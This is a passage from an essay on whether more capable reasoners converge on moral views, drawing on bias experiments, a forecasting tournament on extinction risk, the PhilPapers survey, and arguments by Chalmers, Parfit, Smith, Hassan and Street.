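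The study is good evidence against a broadly transferable skill, at least among undergraduates. It is weaker evidence that the students merely copied their teachers. Thomson's argument is about the violinist, and a student who found it convincing would have no reason to change her mind about the experience machine. A persuasive argument and an unquestioned textbook answer would both change students' judgments only about the cases covered in class.

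Philosophy students may still learn to reason better. Prinzing and Vazquez found that philosophers are, on average, more logical, reflective and open-minded than other people, but that some of the difference appears to come from who chooses to study philosophy. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, which draws on records of more than half a million American undergraduates, presents evidence that the training also helps. Neither finding conflicts with the Warsaw results, because a student can get better at spotting bad inferences without getting better at judging whether to disconnect the violinist.

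### Does intelligence reduce bias?

Clever people might also come to agree because they treat evidence more fairly. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each side found the study that supported its own view much more convincing. Smith's case against trusting philosophers' agreement is based on this tendency, called myside bias.

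Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak concluded in their review *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one experiment they describe, American students read that a German car was unusually likely to kill the occupants of other cars in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. When the dangerous car was a Ford and the question was whether Germany should ban it, about 51% favored a ban. Students with higher test scores were no more even-handed. Specialized training may not help much either. A Polish experiment with 254 law students, *Does an education in law protect against the influence of ideology* (2025), found no support for the hypothesis that more advanced students would be less likely to decide simulated cases in line with their politics.

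In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, but many people look at the 223 and conclude that the cream works. People who were good with numbers were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

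Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Among people with weak numerical skills, partisans were about 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their side. Among those with strong skills, the gap was about 45 points. The researchers proposed that numerate people accept their first impression when it suits their side and do the arithmetic when it doesn't.

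If that pattern were general, better reasoners would move further apart on questions where they already had a stake. But replications have been mixed. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) did not find the effect, and Kahan and Peters replied that they had reproduced it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) gave 746 Western Europeans a version of the task about immigration. Participants again read the numbers in a politically biased way, but the most numerate were no more polarized than the rest. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. It now seems unlikely that numeracy reliably makes political bias worse. But the failed replications don't show that numeracy reduces the bias either, so they give little support to the idea that intelligence brings people together.

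### Four months of argument about extinction

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and nobody had to answer an opponent. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), lasted from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks. They estimated the chances of various disasters alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, then argued in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

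The organizers offered prizes for accurate short-term forecasts and persuasive explanations. They couldn't score the long-term questions until 2100, so they also rewarded participants for predicting others' forecasts. Few people changed their minds much. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

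A follow-up in 2024 brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, and asked them to find the source of their disagreement. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap between the groups narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate.

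The tournament tested factual forecasts, not values. Two people can agree that the chance of extinction is 3% and disagree about how much people alive today should give up to reduce it. The tournament bears on values only indirectly, by showing that capable and motivated people may do little to change one another's minds when events cannot soon settle the question. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and neither group had practice forecasting extinction.

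Some of the short-term questions were eventually resolved. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had been too skeptical, and the result gave them a reason to revise their forecasts that did not depend on either group's arguments.

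### Expertise without feedback

Ethicists rarely get feedback that shows whether their moral judgments are right. If expertise depends on such feedback, they should agree most where their training teaches a standard answer or where a dispute turns out to be about facts. They should be better than the public at defending their views and finding contradictions in other people's, but a change of wording should sway them almost as easily as it sways the public. Where they start from different convictions, more training should often give them better arguments for different conclusions.

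Good arguments could still lead ethicists to agree without any feedback from events, as they do in mathematics. If so, ethicists from separate traditions should give increasingly similar answers even to dilemmas that neither tradition teaches. If their agreement comes from teaching instead, they should agree about Thomson's violinist case but disagree again about a new case that raises the same issue and has no textbook answer.

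## What do philosophers agree on?

Philosophers agree much more about abortion and the death penalty than about which moral theory is true. The best evidence comes from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that the organizers invited 7,685 philosophers to answer up to 100 questions and that 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. About four fifths of the respondents worked in English-speaking countries, and a similar share identified with the analytic tradition, which dominates philosophy in English. The respondents therefore had much of their reading in common. The organizers also drew most of their questions from English-language philosophy and left out non-Western traditions.

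Philosophers who volunteer for a long survey may also differ from those who don't. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to match the profession's mix of genders and specialties. Few results changed by more than 3 percentage points, and the figure for abortion barely changed. But reweighting could not correct for differences they hadn't measured.

The table gives the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned toward each answer. They could choose more than one, and some chose none of those listed.

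| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% |
| Moral realism | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 81.7%, impermissible 13.1% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.1%, permissible 17.7% |
| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64.2%, impermissible 19.5% |
| Economic system | Socialism 53.0%, capitalism 29.5% |
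| Eating animals | Meat is permissible 48.0%, only other animal products are 26.5%, neither is 18.4% |

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties and rights, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. When Bourget and Chalmers counted only people who chose a single theory, virtue ethics still came first, but with just 25%. The majority who favor moral realism also disagree about what moral facts are. On a separate question about the nature of morality, 32% chose a realist view on which moral facts are natural facts, 27% chose a realist view on which they are not, and 21% thought that people in some sense construct moral facts.

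Even philosophers who specialize in ethics do not seem to agree on which moral theory is right. The blog post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that among 132 normative ethicists at leading departments, 46% favored deontology, 36% virtue ethics and 32% consequentialism. A quarter of them accepted some combination.

### Agreement on cases without agreement on theory

Good reasoning could produce this pattern. A consequentialist might defend early abortion by comparing its effects on women with its effects on an embryo that cannot yet feel anything, while a deontologist might appeal to a woman's rights over her own body. If people reach the same verdict from different principles, the verdict doesn't depend on any one of those principles being right. But we would see the same pattern if philosophers picked up the verdict from the educated, mostly secular people around them and then found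 that their favorite theories could accommodate it.

Philosophers divide over abortion mainly by religion. Accepting abortion and believing in God correlated at −0.65, one of the strongest correlations in the survey. None of the three moral theories correlated with views on abortion strongly enough to appear on Bourget and Chalmers's list of the closest correlations. Theory matters more on some other questions. For example, consequentialists were clearly more willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five others (a correlation of 0.42). Two thirds of the respondents were atheists and 19% were theists, and a profession with more theists would almost certainly agree less about abortion. Whether reasoning produced the agreement about abortion therefore depends partly on whether it produced the atheism.

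Philosophers' views on the death penalty vary with nationality. Americans were more likely than others to accept it (a correlation of 0.18) and Europeans were less likely (−0.19). The United States still executes people, while European Union countries do not. The strength of an argument against execution shouldn't depend on nationality, so the views of the surrounding society probably influence philosophers' answers somewhat. But a correlation of this size accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

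Philosophers are almost evenly split on whether eating meat is acceptable. Younger philosophers were more likely to endorse veganism, and the correlation with year of birth (0.27) was the largest that Bourget and Chalmers list for age. Younger philosophers may have met the arguments before they had decades of eating meat to justify, or they may have grown up around more vegans, and either would produce this correlation.

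### Philosophers and other professors

Bourget and Chalmers surveyed only philosophers. To separate the influence of philosophy from that of a university education, we would want to ask professors of chemistry or history the same questions. In American opinion polls, people with postgraduate degrees are more likely than people without a college education to support legal abortion and oppose the death penalty. Philosophers' majorities on these questions may therefore be due in good part to views common among educated people. The comparison is loose because pollsters usually ask what the law should allow, and a person can think abortion is wrong but should be legal.

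Views on eating meat allow a closer comparison. Bourget and Chalmers cite earlier work by Eric Schwitzgebel in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat as morally bad. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked professors outside philosophy the same question, and only 19% rated it as bad.

Those professors had similar educations and worked at similar universities, so a general academic milieu explains the gap poorly. Something about philosophy or philosophers must account for it. Many philosophy students read arguments against eating meat in their first year, and those arguments may be good. But the students also join departments where more of their colleagues have given up meat, and people who already worry about animals may be more likely to study philosophy.

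### Who changed between 2009 and 2020?

Bourget and Chalmers had run a smaller survey in 2009, so they could check whether philosophers' views had changed. They measured each answer's swing, which is the change in its support relative to the other answers. Among people who responded in both years, most swings over the eleven years were under 2 percentage points.

Bourget and Chalmers think the small swings tend to confirm the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, but the swings are better evidence that these philosophers did not converge. A swing is the net change in a view's support, so if 15 philosophers in a hundred gave up moral realism and another 15 adopted it, the swing would be zero even though 30 had changed their minds.

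The largest swing among the same people concerned the trolley problem. The share who would divert the trolley fell from 75% to 67%, which looks like a group reasoning its way into less agreement. The survey itself may have caused much of this through the order effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, because the organizers had added the footbridge case in 2020. Among those who refused to push the man, about 33% of respondents who had seen the footbridge first also refused to divert the trolley, compared with about 17% of those who had seen it second. (Both figures leave out people who gave no definite answer.)

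A department's views can change even when its members' views don't. Belief in a priori knowledge, or knowledge that does not rest on experience, rose from 71% to 75% across comparable departments but fell from 74% to 72% among people who answered both surveys. Support for naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy should be continuous with science, fell from 50% to 43% across the departments but rose slightly among people who answered both surveys. Bourget and Chalmers attribute much of the difference to younger faculty who had not taken the 2009 survey.

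As with the animal ethicists, the departmental figures alone don't show that anyone changed their mind. A persuasive new argument for a priori knowledge may have played a part, since philosophers form many of their views as students, before anyone surveys them as faculty. But hiring committees may have preferred candidates who accepted a priori knowledge, or more graduate schools may have taught that view. Only a study that followed students from when they started philosophy, including those who later left, could distinguish between these explanations.

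### Believers who became philosophers of religion

Selection is easiest to see in the philosophy of religion. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, 78% of specialists in the field believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers note that specializing can change people's views and that people's views can lead them into a specialty, but their data do not show which happened. It is therefore unclear whether atheists should worry that the people who know the arguments best mostly reject atheism.

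De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed. According to a summary by the blog Skeptic Ink, the most common reason was "faith seeking understanding", the wish of religious people to better understand what they already believed. Many others saw their work as a way to spread their faith. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, quotes De Cruz as finding that 17 respondents (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who had met philosophical objections to theism, while 13 (9.4%) had gone from atheism or agnosticism to religious belief.

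Four more respondents moved away from religion than toward it. Most of the respondents were theists, so theists must have been the majority from the start, and philosophy cannot have created that majority by converting unbelievers.

The same figures don't show that the arguments favor atheism because, as Rasmussen points out, a group made up mostly of theists has more people who can lose their faith than people who can find it. The percentages imply about 139 respondents. If 100 of them were religious to begin with, then 17% of the believers lost their faith, while 33% of the nonbelievers found one.

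De Cruz recruited volunteers through a mailing list and blogs, so they may not be typical. They also had to judge for themselves what had influenced them. De Cruz expects such reports to understate the role of upbringing, because philosophers like to think that they follow arguments. Philosophers' prior beliefs also seem to affect how they judge arguments once they are in the field. In studies De Cruz cites, theists rated arguments for God's existence more highly than atheists did, and the reverse was true of arguments against it.

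The specialists may still be right. Most atheists avoid the subject, and some may never have examined its best arguments. But if believers are much more likely to enter the field, the number of believers in it is weak evidence of how good those arguments are.

Selection by prior belief is less likely to explain specialists' views in decision theory, because few people have an opinion on its best-known puzzle before they study it. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Among survey respondents who chose a side, 77% of decision theorists would take both boxes, compared with 54% of other philosophers. These percentages are rough, because only 48 decision theorists chose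 a side. The specialists may have followed a good argument, or they may have learned the answer from their teachers. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* considers them badly wrong and suggests that the culture of analytic philosophy may be the reason.

Ethicists disapprove of eating meat more often than their colleagues do. Asking them De Cruz's questions too could show whether they already disapproved when they chose the subject.

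### Chalmers's case against convergence

Chalmers (2014) argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than scientists have about theirs. Philosophy's big questions include how mind and body are related, whether there is a God, and what the fundamental principles of morality are. Today's big questions are big partly because people still disagree about them, so Chalmers counts the questions that people considered big at the start of a period.

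In the 2009 survey of philosophers that Chalmers relies on, only one of 30 questions had an answer with more than 80% support. On 23, the leading answer had less than 60%. Without surveys from 1809 and 1909, Chalmers uses two famous lists of problems for a comparison over time. The mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 open problems in 1900, and by Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven more. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in it.

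The comparison is suggestive but a little unfair, because Hilbert was looking for problems that mathematicians could hope to solve, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had resisted solution for centuries. Still, Chalmers's conclusion is hard to dispute for moral theory, where the survey found roughly equal support for three rival theories.

Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophical premises are too easy to deny. Mathematicians start from axioms, and scientists from observations, that hardly anyone in their field disputes. A philosopher usually needs at least one premise that an opponent can reject with little difficulty. Someone who hears an argument against eating meat can deny that fish suffer, or that one customer's choices affect how many animals farmers raise. Both sides end up with more sophisticated positions but still disagree.

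Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations of why philosophers disagree. Some concern the questions themselves, which may have no objective answers, may be too far removed from any data, or may persist only because people use the same words in different senses. Others concern philosophers, who may be subject to social pressures or psychological flaws, or may, like all humans, not have evolved to be good at philosophy. The explanation most popular among philosophers is that questions stop counting as philosophy once someone finds a reliable way to answer them, as many did when physics, psychology and economics became separate disciplines. If so, philosophers seem unable to agree partly because the questions they could agree on now belong to other disciplines. Chalmers accepts some of this but points out that the new disciplines often left the biggest questions unanswered. Psychologists,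 for instance, have not settled how mind and body are related.

The social explanation is the closest to the idea of a shared milieu. Chalmers grants that the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine's influence on graduate students helped make the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths unpopular, which fits G. A. Cohen's observation about Oxford and Harvard. But scientists have powerful teachers too, and they converge anyway, so social pressure alone does not explain why philosophers disagree more than scientists do. It may still explain some of philosophers' agreement. Chalmers suggests that their consensus that all people are equal reflects a convergence in society more generally.

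More capable reasoners might agree more than human philosophers do. The philosophers Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen suspect that humans are not clever enough to answer the big questions. Chalmers is undecided, but notes that if they are right, we might enhance our own intelligence or build artificial minds that could find the answers. Greater intelligence would help if philosophers disagree because they make mistakes or miss good arguments. If they instead start from different premises that nobody is obliged to accept, it might only make them better at defending those premises.

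### Have philosophers already solved their old problems?

One way to resist Chalmers's pessimism is to deny that philosophers should be trying to converge. In *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, Keren argues that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand its problems, and that people can understand a problem better without agreeing on its answer. Many philosophers seem sympathetic, since 56% of respondents to the 2020 survey chose understanding as one of philosophy's most important aims and 42% chose truth or knowledge. Keren's argument may be a good defense of philosophy, but it gives us no reason to expect better reasoners to agree.

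Stoljar's *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* makes the bolder claim that philosophers have solved a reasonable number of their old problems, and that people overlook this because new problems on the same topics have replaced them. René Descartes, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that the mind cannot be physical. He assumed that matter is nothing but extension in space, and thinking plausibly isn't a matter of taking up space. His argument failed because philosophers and scientists later agreed that matter is something that fills space, and nobody could claim to have as clear an idea of what that something is as Descartes thought he had. Philosophers still debate whether consciousness is physical, but this is a different problem from Descartes's.

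Stoljar gives a similar account of David Hume's argument that it is irrational to draw conclusions about the future from past experience. Hume assumed that evidence supports a conclusion only by logically guaranteeing it. Almost all philosophers now reject that assumption, since evidence can also make a conclusion probable. In both cases, philosophers made progress by discovering that a limit they had taken for granted was not real.

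These are good examples of convergence, and in Descartes's case it came about partly because of how matter turned out to behave. But a question can also disappear because people lose interest in it. In a debate described by Oxford University Press (2018), the philosopher Carlos Fraenkel argues that today's philosophers work on quite different questions from those of the past, and concludes that there has been neither continuity nor progress. To answer Fraenkel, an optimist has to show case by case that philosophers dropped a question because they found what was wrong with it.

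That is harder to show in ethics. Aristotle thought that some people are slaves by nature, and no serious philosopher defends that view today. This fits Stoljar's pattern, since the view rested on an assumption about human differences that turned out to be false. But philosophers gave it up over the same centuries in which their societies turned against slavery. We can't tell from their agreement today whether they led that change or followed it.

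## Does moral realism predict agreement?

Moral realism alone does not predict that good reasoners will agree. There is a fact about whether Cleopatra sneezed on her tenth birthday, but no amount of intelligence will ever uncover it. Moral truths could be equally undiscoverable, or discoverable only by some minds. A realist who expects agreement must also claim that good reasoners can discover the moral truths regardless of what they believed beforehand.

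People could also agree even if realism were false. Nearly all humans feel pain, live in groups and depend on adults for years as children. These shared conditions might lead them to similar values even if nothing were valuable independently of what they wanted. Shared rules of reasoning might have the same effect. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity, in herself and in others. If she is right, consistent agents would converge on a moral principle whose authority comes from their own wills.

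Many realists do expect agreement, though. They accept the ideal convergence claim that fully informed and rational reasoners would agree in their moral judgements. Derek Parfit and Michael Smith made two of the best-known arguments for it.

### Parfit's mountain

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that nearly all of us would have similar beliefs about what we have reason to do if we knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. This claim was important to him because if other people still disagreed with him under those conditions, he would have to believe that he could recognize moral truths and they could not. He saw no reason to think he had such a special ability.

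Moral philosophers seem to be a counterexample, because they know the arguments and still disagree about the main theories. Parfit replied that the theories are closer than they seem.

1. Kant asked which principles a person could will everyone to follow. In Parfit's revised version, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. Some principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Rule consequentialists tell us to follow these.
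3. Everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose those principles. Some people would lose by them, but their personal reasons are never decisive, since a person could rationally give up even her life to save several strangers.
4. No principles that would make things go significantly worse are ones that everyone could rationally choose.
5. The Kantian and the rule consequentialist should therefore follow the same principles.

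Parfit added the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that the same principles pass this test, and called the combined view the Triple Theory. He wrote that supporters of the theories it combines had been "climbing the mountain on different sides".

Mark Schroeder, reviewing *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, objects that the argument relies on views about reasons that many Kantians reject. A Kantian who denies the third step, for example, can keep her theory and ignore the conclusion. Schroeder contrasts this with an argument by the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who tried to lead believers in common-sense moral rules to utilitarianism using only premises they already held. If that argument worked, it would show that they were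 committed to agreeing with him. Even Sidgwick didn't think he could do the same for egoists, who ultimately care only about themselves.

Parfit's argument is therefore better evidence that the theories can be reconciled than that their defenders would reconcile them after enough thought. Even if the theories were reconciled, they might forbid the same acts for the sake of different final goals.

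### Michael Smith's rational agents

Michael Smith's version, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), is about desires. On his account, you have a reason to do something if your fully rational self would want you to do it. Being fully rational means having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly, which includes making your desires coherent. When people argue about what there is reason to do, they assume they are looking for a common answer. Smith concluded that there are moral facts only if all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances.

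Most realists could accept that rational agents would never agree, but on this account such disagreement would mean that there are no moral facts. The account also stretches the usual definition of realism, because it ties moral facts to what agents would want. But if every possible agent would end up with the same desires, the facts would not depend on the desires that anyone happens to have now.

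Michael Smith supported this ambitious claim with historical evidence. He wrote that moral argument "tends to elicit the agreement of our fellows", and that the best explanation is that people are converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths" (quoted in Hassan 2019, *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*). He had in mind changes of view about slavery, democracy, and the rights of women and workers. Michael Huemer has since made a similar argument at greater length.

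### The argument from disagreement

Opponents of realism argue that if there were moral truths people could know, there would be few fundamental moral disagreements. Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist between people who were rational, open to evidence and fully informed about the non-moral facts. The opponents claim that there are many such disagreements, and conclude that there are no moral truths people could know.

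Scientists disagree too, but J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that they usually do so because their evidence is inadequate. He thought moral disagreements were better explained by the different ways of life people take part in. Scientists also tend to agree on which experiment would settle a dispute, whereas people who disagree about morality often have no shared method for settling theirs.

A realist can answer that moral truths are hard or impossible to know, but then realism no longer predicts agreement. The more common answer is that few disagreements are fundamental. Two sisters might disagree about whether to tell their mother that her cancer is terminal, because one thinks the news would crush her and the other thinks she would want to put her affairs in order. If they found an old letter in which their mother had said what she would want, they might stop arguing at once. Realists think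 many public disputes are like this, and they attribute much of the rest to stubbornness, self-interest and poor reasoning. Their view also allows a few exceptions. Hassan grants that a single permanent dispute about whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity would not refute realism.

Some disputes seem to persist even when people agree on the relevant facts. One of the sisters might concede that the news would make their mother's last months worse and still think it wrong to deceive her. Neither sister is obviously ignorant or biased, and people have argued about such cases for a very long time. A realist can always suspect a hidden bias, but then needs a way to detect it that doesn't rely on someone having reached the wrong conclusion.

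Explaining disagreement by bias is also awkward for a realist who wants to use agreement as evidence. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers, for example, could produce agreement too.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have become more alike. But he argues that this supports realism only if people came to agree because they recognized good arguments. They might instead have agreed for what he calls arational reasons, which have nothing to do with whether an argument is sound.

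This can happen during a debate. Some speakers win through eloquence or good looks, and Hassan cites an experiment in which young Chinese men accepted unfair offers more readily from attractive women. Sometimes one side cannot argue back, as when a colonial power controls the institutions through which a people would have passed on its own outlook.

People can also come to agree without debating. A football team needs shirts of one color, though it hardly matters which, and a society might settle on common rules for much the same reason. Rulers can reward agreement too. Non-Muslims in early Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook, and Hassan suggests that later generations came to hold it sincerely.

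Hassan's most instructive example is an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in the 1930s. Sherif showed people a stationary point of light in a dark room, where it seemed to drift. Their reports of its movement differed widely at first, then converged once they gave them aloud in a group. Hassan suggests that they were afraid of standing out. But they largely kept to the group's estimate when Sherif later tested them alone, so many of them probably believed it. This is more troubling for a realist than fear would be, because it would mean that honest people reached a stable agreement about a movement that never took place.

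Hassan goes too far when he concludes that the mere possibility of such explanations defeats the realist's argument. Chemists might have given up phlogiston because they feared their colleagues, but that possibility does little to weaken the case for oxygen. We need to know which explanation fits the record of how people changed their minds. Hassan is right that Michael Smith did not supply that record, but an anti-realist who attributes moral change to power and fashion has to supply one too.

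Hassan also limits his argument to ordinary people and leaves open whether agreement among moral philosophers would be better evidence.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street thinks we should be suspicious of even the moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares. People in most cultures believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that favors should be returned, and that their own survival is worth something. A realist might see this agreement as widespread knowledge of the moral truth. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) explains it by natural selection, since creatures who felt otherwise would have left fewer descendants. This is a debunking explanation that appeals to a shared background older than any culture.

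Street thinks that natural selection shaped our moral judgements indirectly, through basic tendencies such as the pull to protect one's young, which chimpanzees seem to feel too. Those tendencies influenced the judgements that people later learned to put into words, question and sometimes reject. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel called upon to kill the offspring of other males, and females might not hold it against them. Our considered moral views would presumably differ too.

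A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures are related to the moral truths. Street argues that both possible answers fail.

Suppose first that the evolutionary forces that shaped our values are unrelated to moral truth. It would then be remarkable luck if our values matched it. Street doubts that reasoning could correct the errors. She accepts that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but points out that we can only criticize one value by relying on others. If evolution distorted most of our values, we would be judging distorted values by other distorted values. On this view, reflection could make human values more coherent, and perhaps more alike, without bringing them any closer to the truth.

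Street thinks the tracking account, which says that evolution favored ancestors who could recognize moral truths, is poor science. Noticing a fire helps an animal because fire burns, but it is much harder to say what would happen to an animal that failed to notice an independent moral truth. When parents felt bound to look after their children, more of those children survived, whether or not the parents really had a duty to do so. This explanation is simpler, and it also covers tendencies that many of us now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of our own group. It would be strange to explain that tendency by saying that our ancestors correctly perceived that outsiders matter less.

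### How realists answer

Some realists defend the tracking account directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. Naturalists, who identify moral facts with ordinary natural facts, can defend the account more easily than most realists. If moral facts were facts about what helps creatures to flourish, for example, animals could have evolved to notice them. Street answers that we would still have to decide which natural facts are the moral ones, and that we would use the same evolved judgements to do so.

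Other realists suggest that moral knowledge is a by-product of some more general ability, just as we can do astrophysics even though evolution did not select our ancestors for it. Anyone who expects intelligence to bring moral agreement probably needs something like this view, because it would allow any sufficiently intelligent species to find the moral truth. Street replies that the ability to grasp independent moral truths would have to be highly specialized, and that such an ability could no more appear by accident than a fully developed eye.

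The comparison with the eye seems unfair if general reasoning is enough to discover moral truths, as it is to prove theorems. But proofs need axioms, so the realist would have to show that any intelligent being would accept at least one moral premise, whatever it already cared about.

A different reply, which *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes as common, is that Street's argument proves too much. If evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it should also undermine realism about reasons for belief, and it is very hard to accept that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes. Street thinks her argument can be extended to reasons for belief. Readers who find that incredible have some reason to suspect that the original argument has a flaw.

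In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) thinks that a realist may rely on her moral beliefs when judging whether evolution misled her. We believe that kindness is good and that evolution made us fairly kind, so we may conclude that evolution did not do too badly. Chappell admits that this is circular but doubts that any belief could survive a demand for wholly independent proof. He borrows Parfit's example of a clock, which nobody could show to be right without assuming something about the time.

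Street compares this to insisting, without evidence, that one has won the New York Lottery. There are countless coherent sets of values, and she sees no reason to think that ours is the correct one. Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal chances because a random draw picks the winner. No such draw settled whether pain is bad, and he sees no reason to treat "pain is bad" and "pain is good" as equally likely.

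This is a reasonable defense of realism, but it gives up the prediction of agreement. Chappell thinks moral knowledge requires the right psychology, including, for instance, a disposition to treat pain as bad. An alien species that lacked this psychology could reason flawlessly and still end up with false moral beliefs. Chappell and the aliens would each think the other mistaken, and argument might never bring them to agree. If humans agreed with one another, it would be largely because they had started with similar dispositions.

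### An ideally coherent Caligula

Street's examples include people she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One, invented by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose main aim is to make others suffer. He knows all the facts, makes no logical mistakes, and has no desire that conflicts with this aim. Another wants only to count blades of grass. Street thinks these people are not mistaken about what they have reason to do, however much the rest of us may want to stop Caligula.

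Many philosophers take this as proof that Street's view is wrong. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010) summarizes some of her replies. She says that probably no human being has ever been so coherent, and that the real Caligula certainly wasn't. She also thinks that if we could picture the imaginary Caligula in full detail, his reasons would seem less counterintuitive. He would be more like an alien than a cruel man, and our intuitions about cruel men may not be a good guide to him.

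A coherent eccentric is also harder to imagine than it seems. Parfit described a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought plainly irrational. Street defends him. But as Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), if the man's indifference ended once Tuesday began, he would schedule operations on Monday that he would bitterly regret on Tuesday. If coherence includes avoiding conflict with one's future self, it rules out that man but not Caligula, whose cruelty never changes.

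Caligula is a bigger problem for Michael Smith than for Parfit. Parfit predicted that nearly all of us would agree, and an imaginary person does not refute a prediction about actual people. Smith's claim covers every fully rational agent, so he has to say that Caligula is not fully rational. It is difficult to explain what is wrong with Caligula's reasoning without simply pointing to his values.

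### Defining the dissenters away

The ideal convergence claim is empty if an "ideal" reasoner is by definition one who reaches the right moral answers. A wine club could similarly make it true that all good tasters prefer Burgundy by refusing to count anyone who prefers Bordeaux as a good taster, but we would learn nothing about wine from that.

Few philosophers define the term so crudely, but vaguer conditions can bring in the same definition. Parfit's reasoners must be free of "distorting influences", and we may be tempted to count whatever leads people to disagree with us as a distortion. They must also share the same concepts. Schroeder observes that, by Parfit's account, Bernard Williams lacked the concept of a reason, and Korsgaard, Gibbard and Simon Blackburn lacked normative concepts altogether. Excluding those philosophers would exclude several of Parfit's ablest critics. Schroeder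 adds that it would also exclude allies, because many of the philosophers Parfit dismisses agree with him about which things matter.

Chappell describes the right psychology as one that fits the moral facts, whatever they are. He legitimately uses this idea to explain how moral knowledge is possible. But if we defined ideal reasoners as having this psychology, they would agree about basic moral matters by definition.

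To avoid circular reasoning, we have to identify good reasoners without looking at their moral conclusions. Suppose that 80 people in a group of 100 accept a moral claim and 20 reject it. If we exclude the 20 for being morally blind, agreement rises to 100%, but we have learned nothing. Suppose instead that we test everyone on logic and evidence in subjects unrelated to morality, and that 15 people on each side fail. Among those who pass, 65 accept the claim and 5 reject it, so agreement rises to about 93%. This result is informative because the test could have excluded mostly supporters, though selection or a shared education might still explain it.

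Caligula would pass a neutral test of ideal reasoning, which is a problem for the defender of convergence. We might add that an ideal reasoner must vividly imagine what other people feel, but Caligula can do that too, and it is part of what he enjoys. If we require that imagining other people's pain should make him want to relieve it, we have made sympathy a condition of being rational. Perhaps it is one, but those who defend Caligula's rationality deny this, so it needs a separate argument.

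### Reasoners with no human ancestry

Humans share so much history that we cannot easily use their agreement to tell these views apart. Capable reasoners without that shared history would be more informative. The table shows what we would naturally expect if each view were true.

| View | What to expect of them |
|---|---|
| Realism, with moral truths that any good reasoner can discover (Parfit's hope, extended beyond humans) | They come to agree with us as both sides reason better, whatever they first valued |
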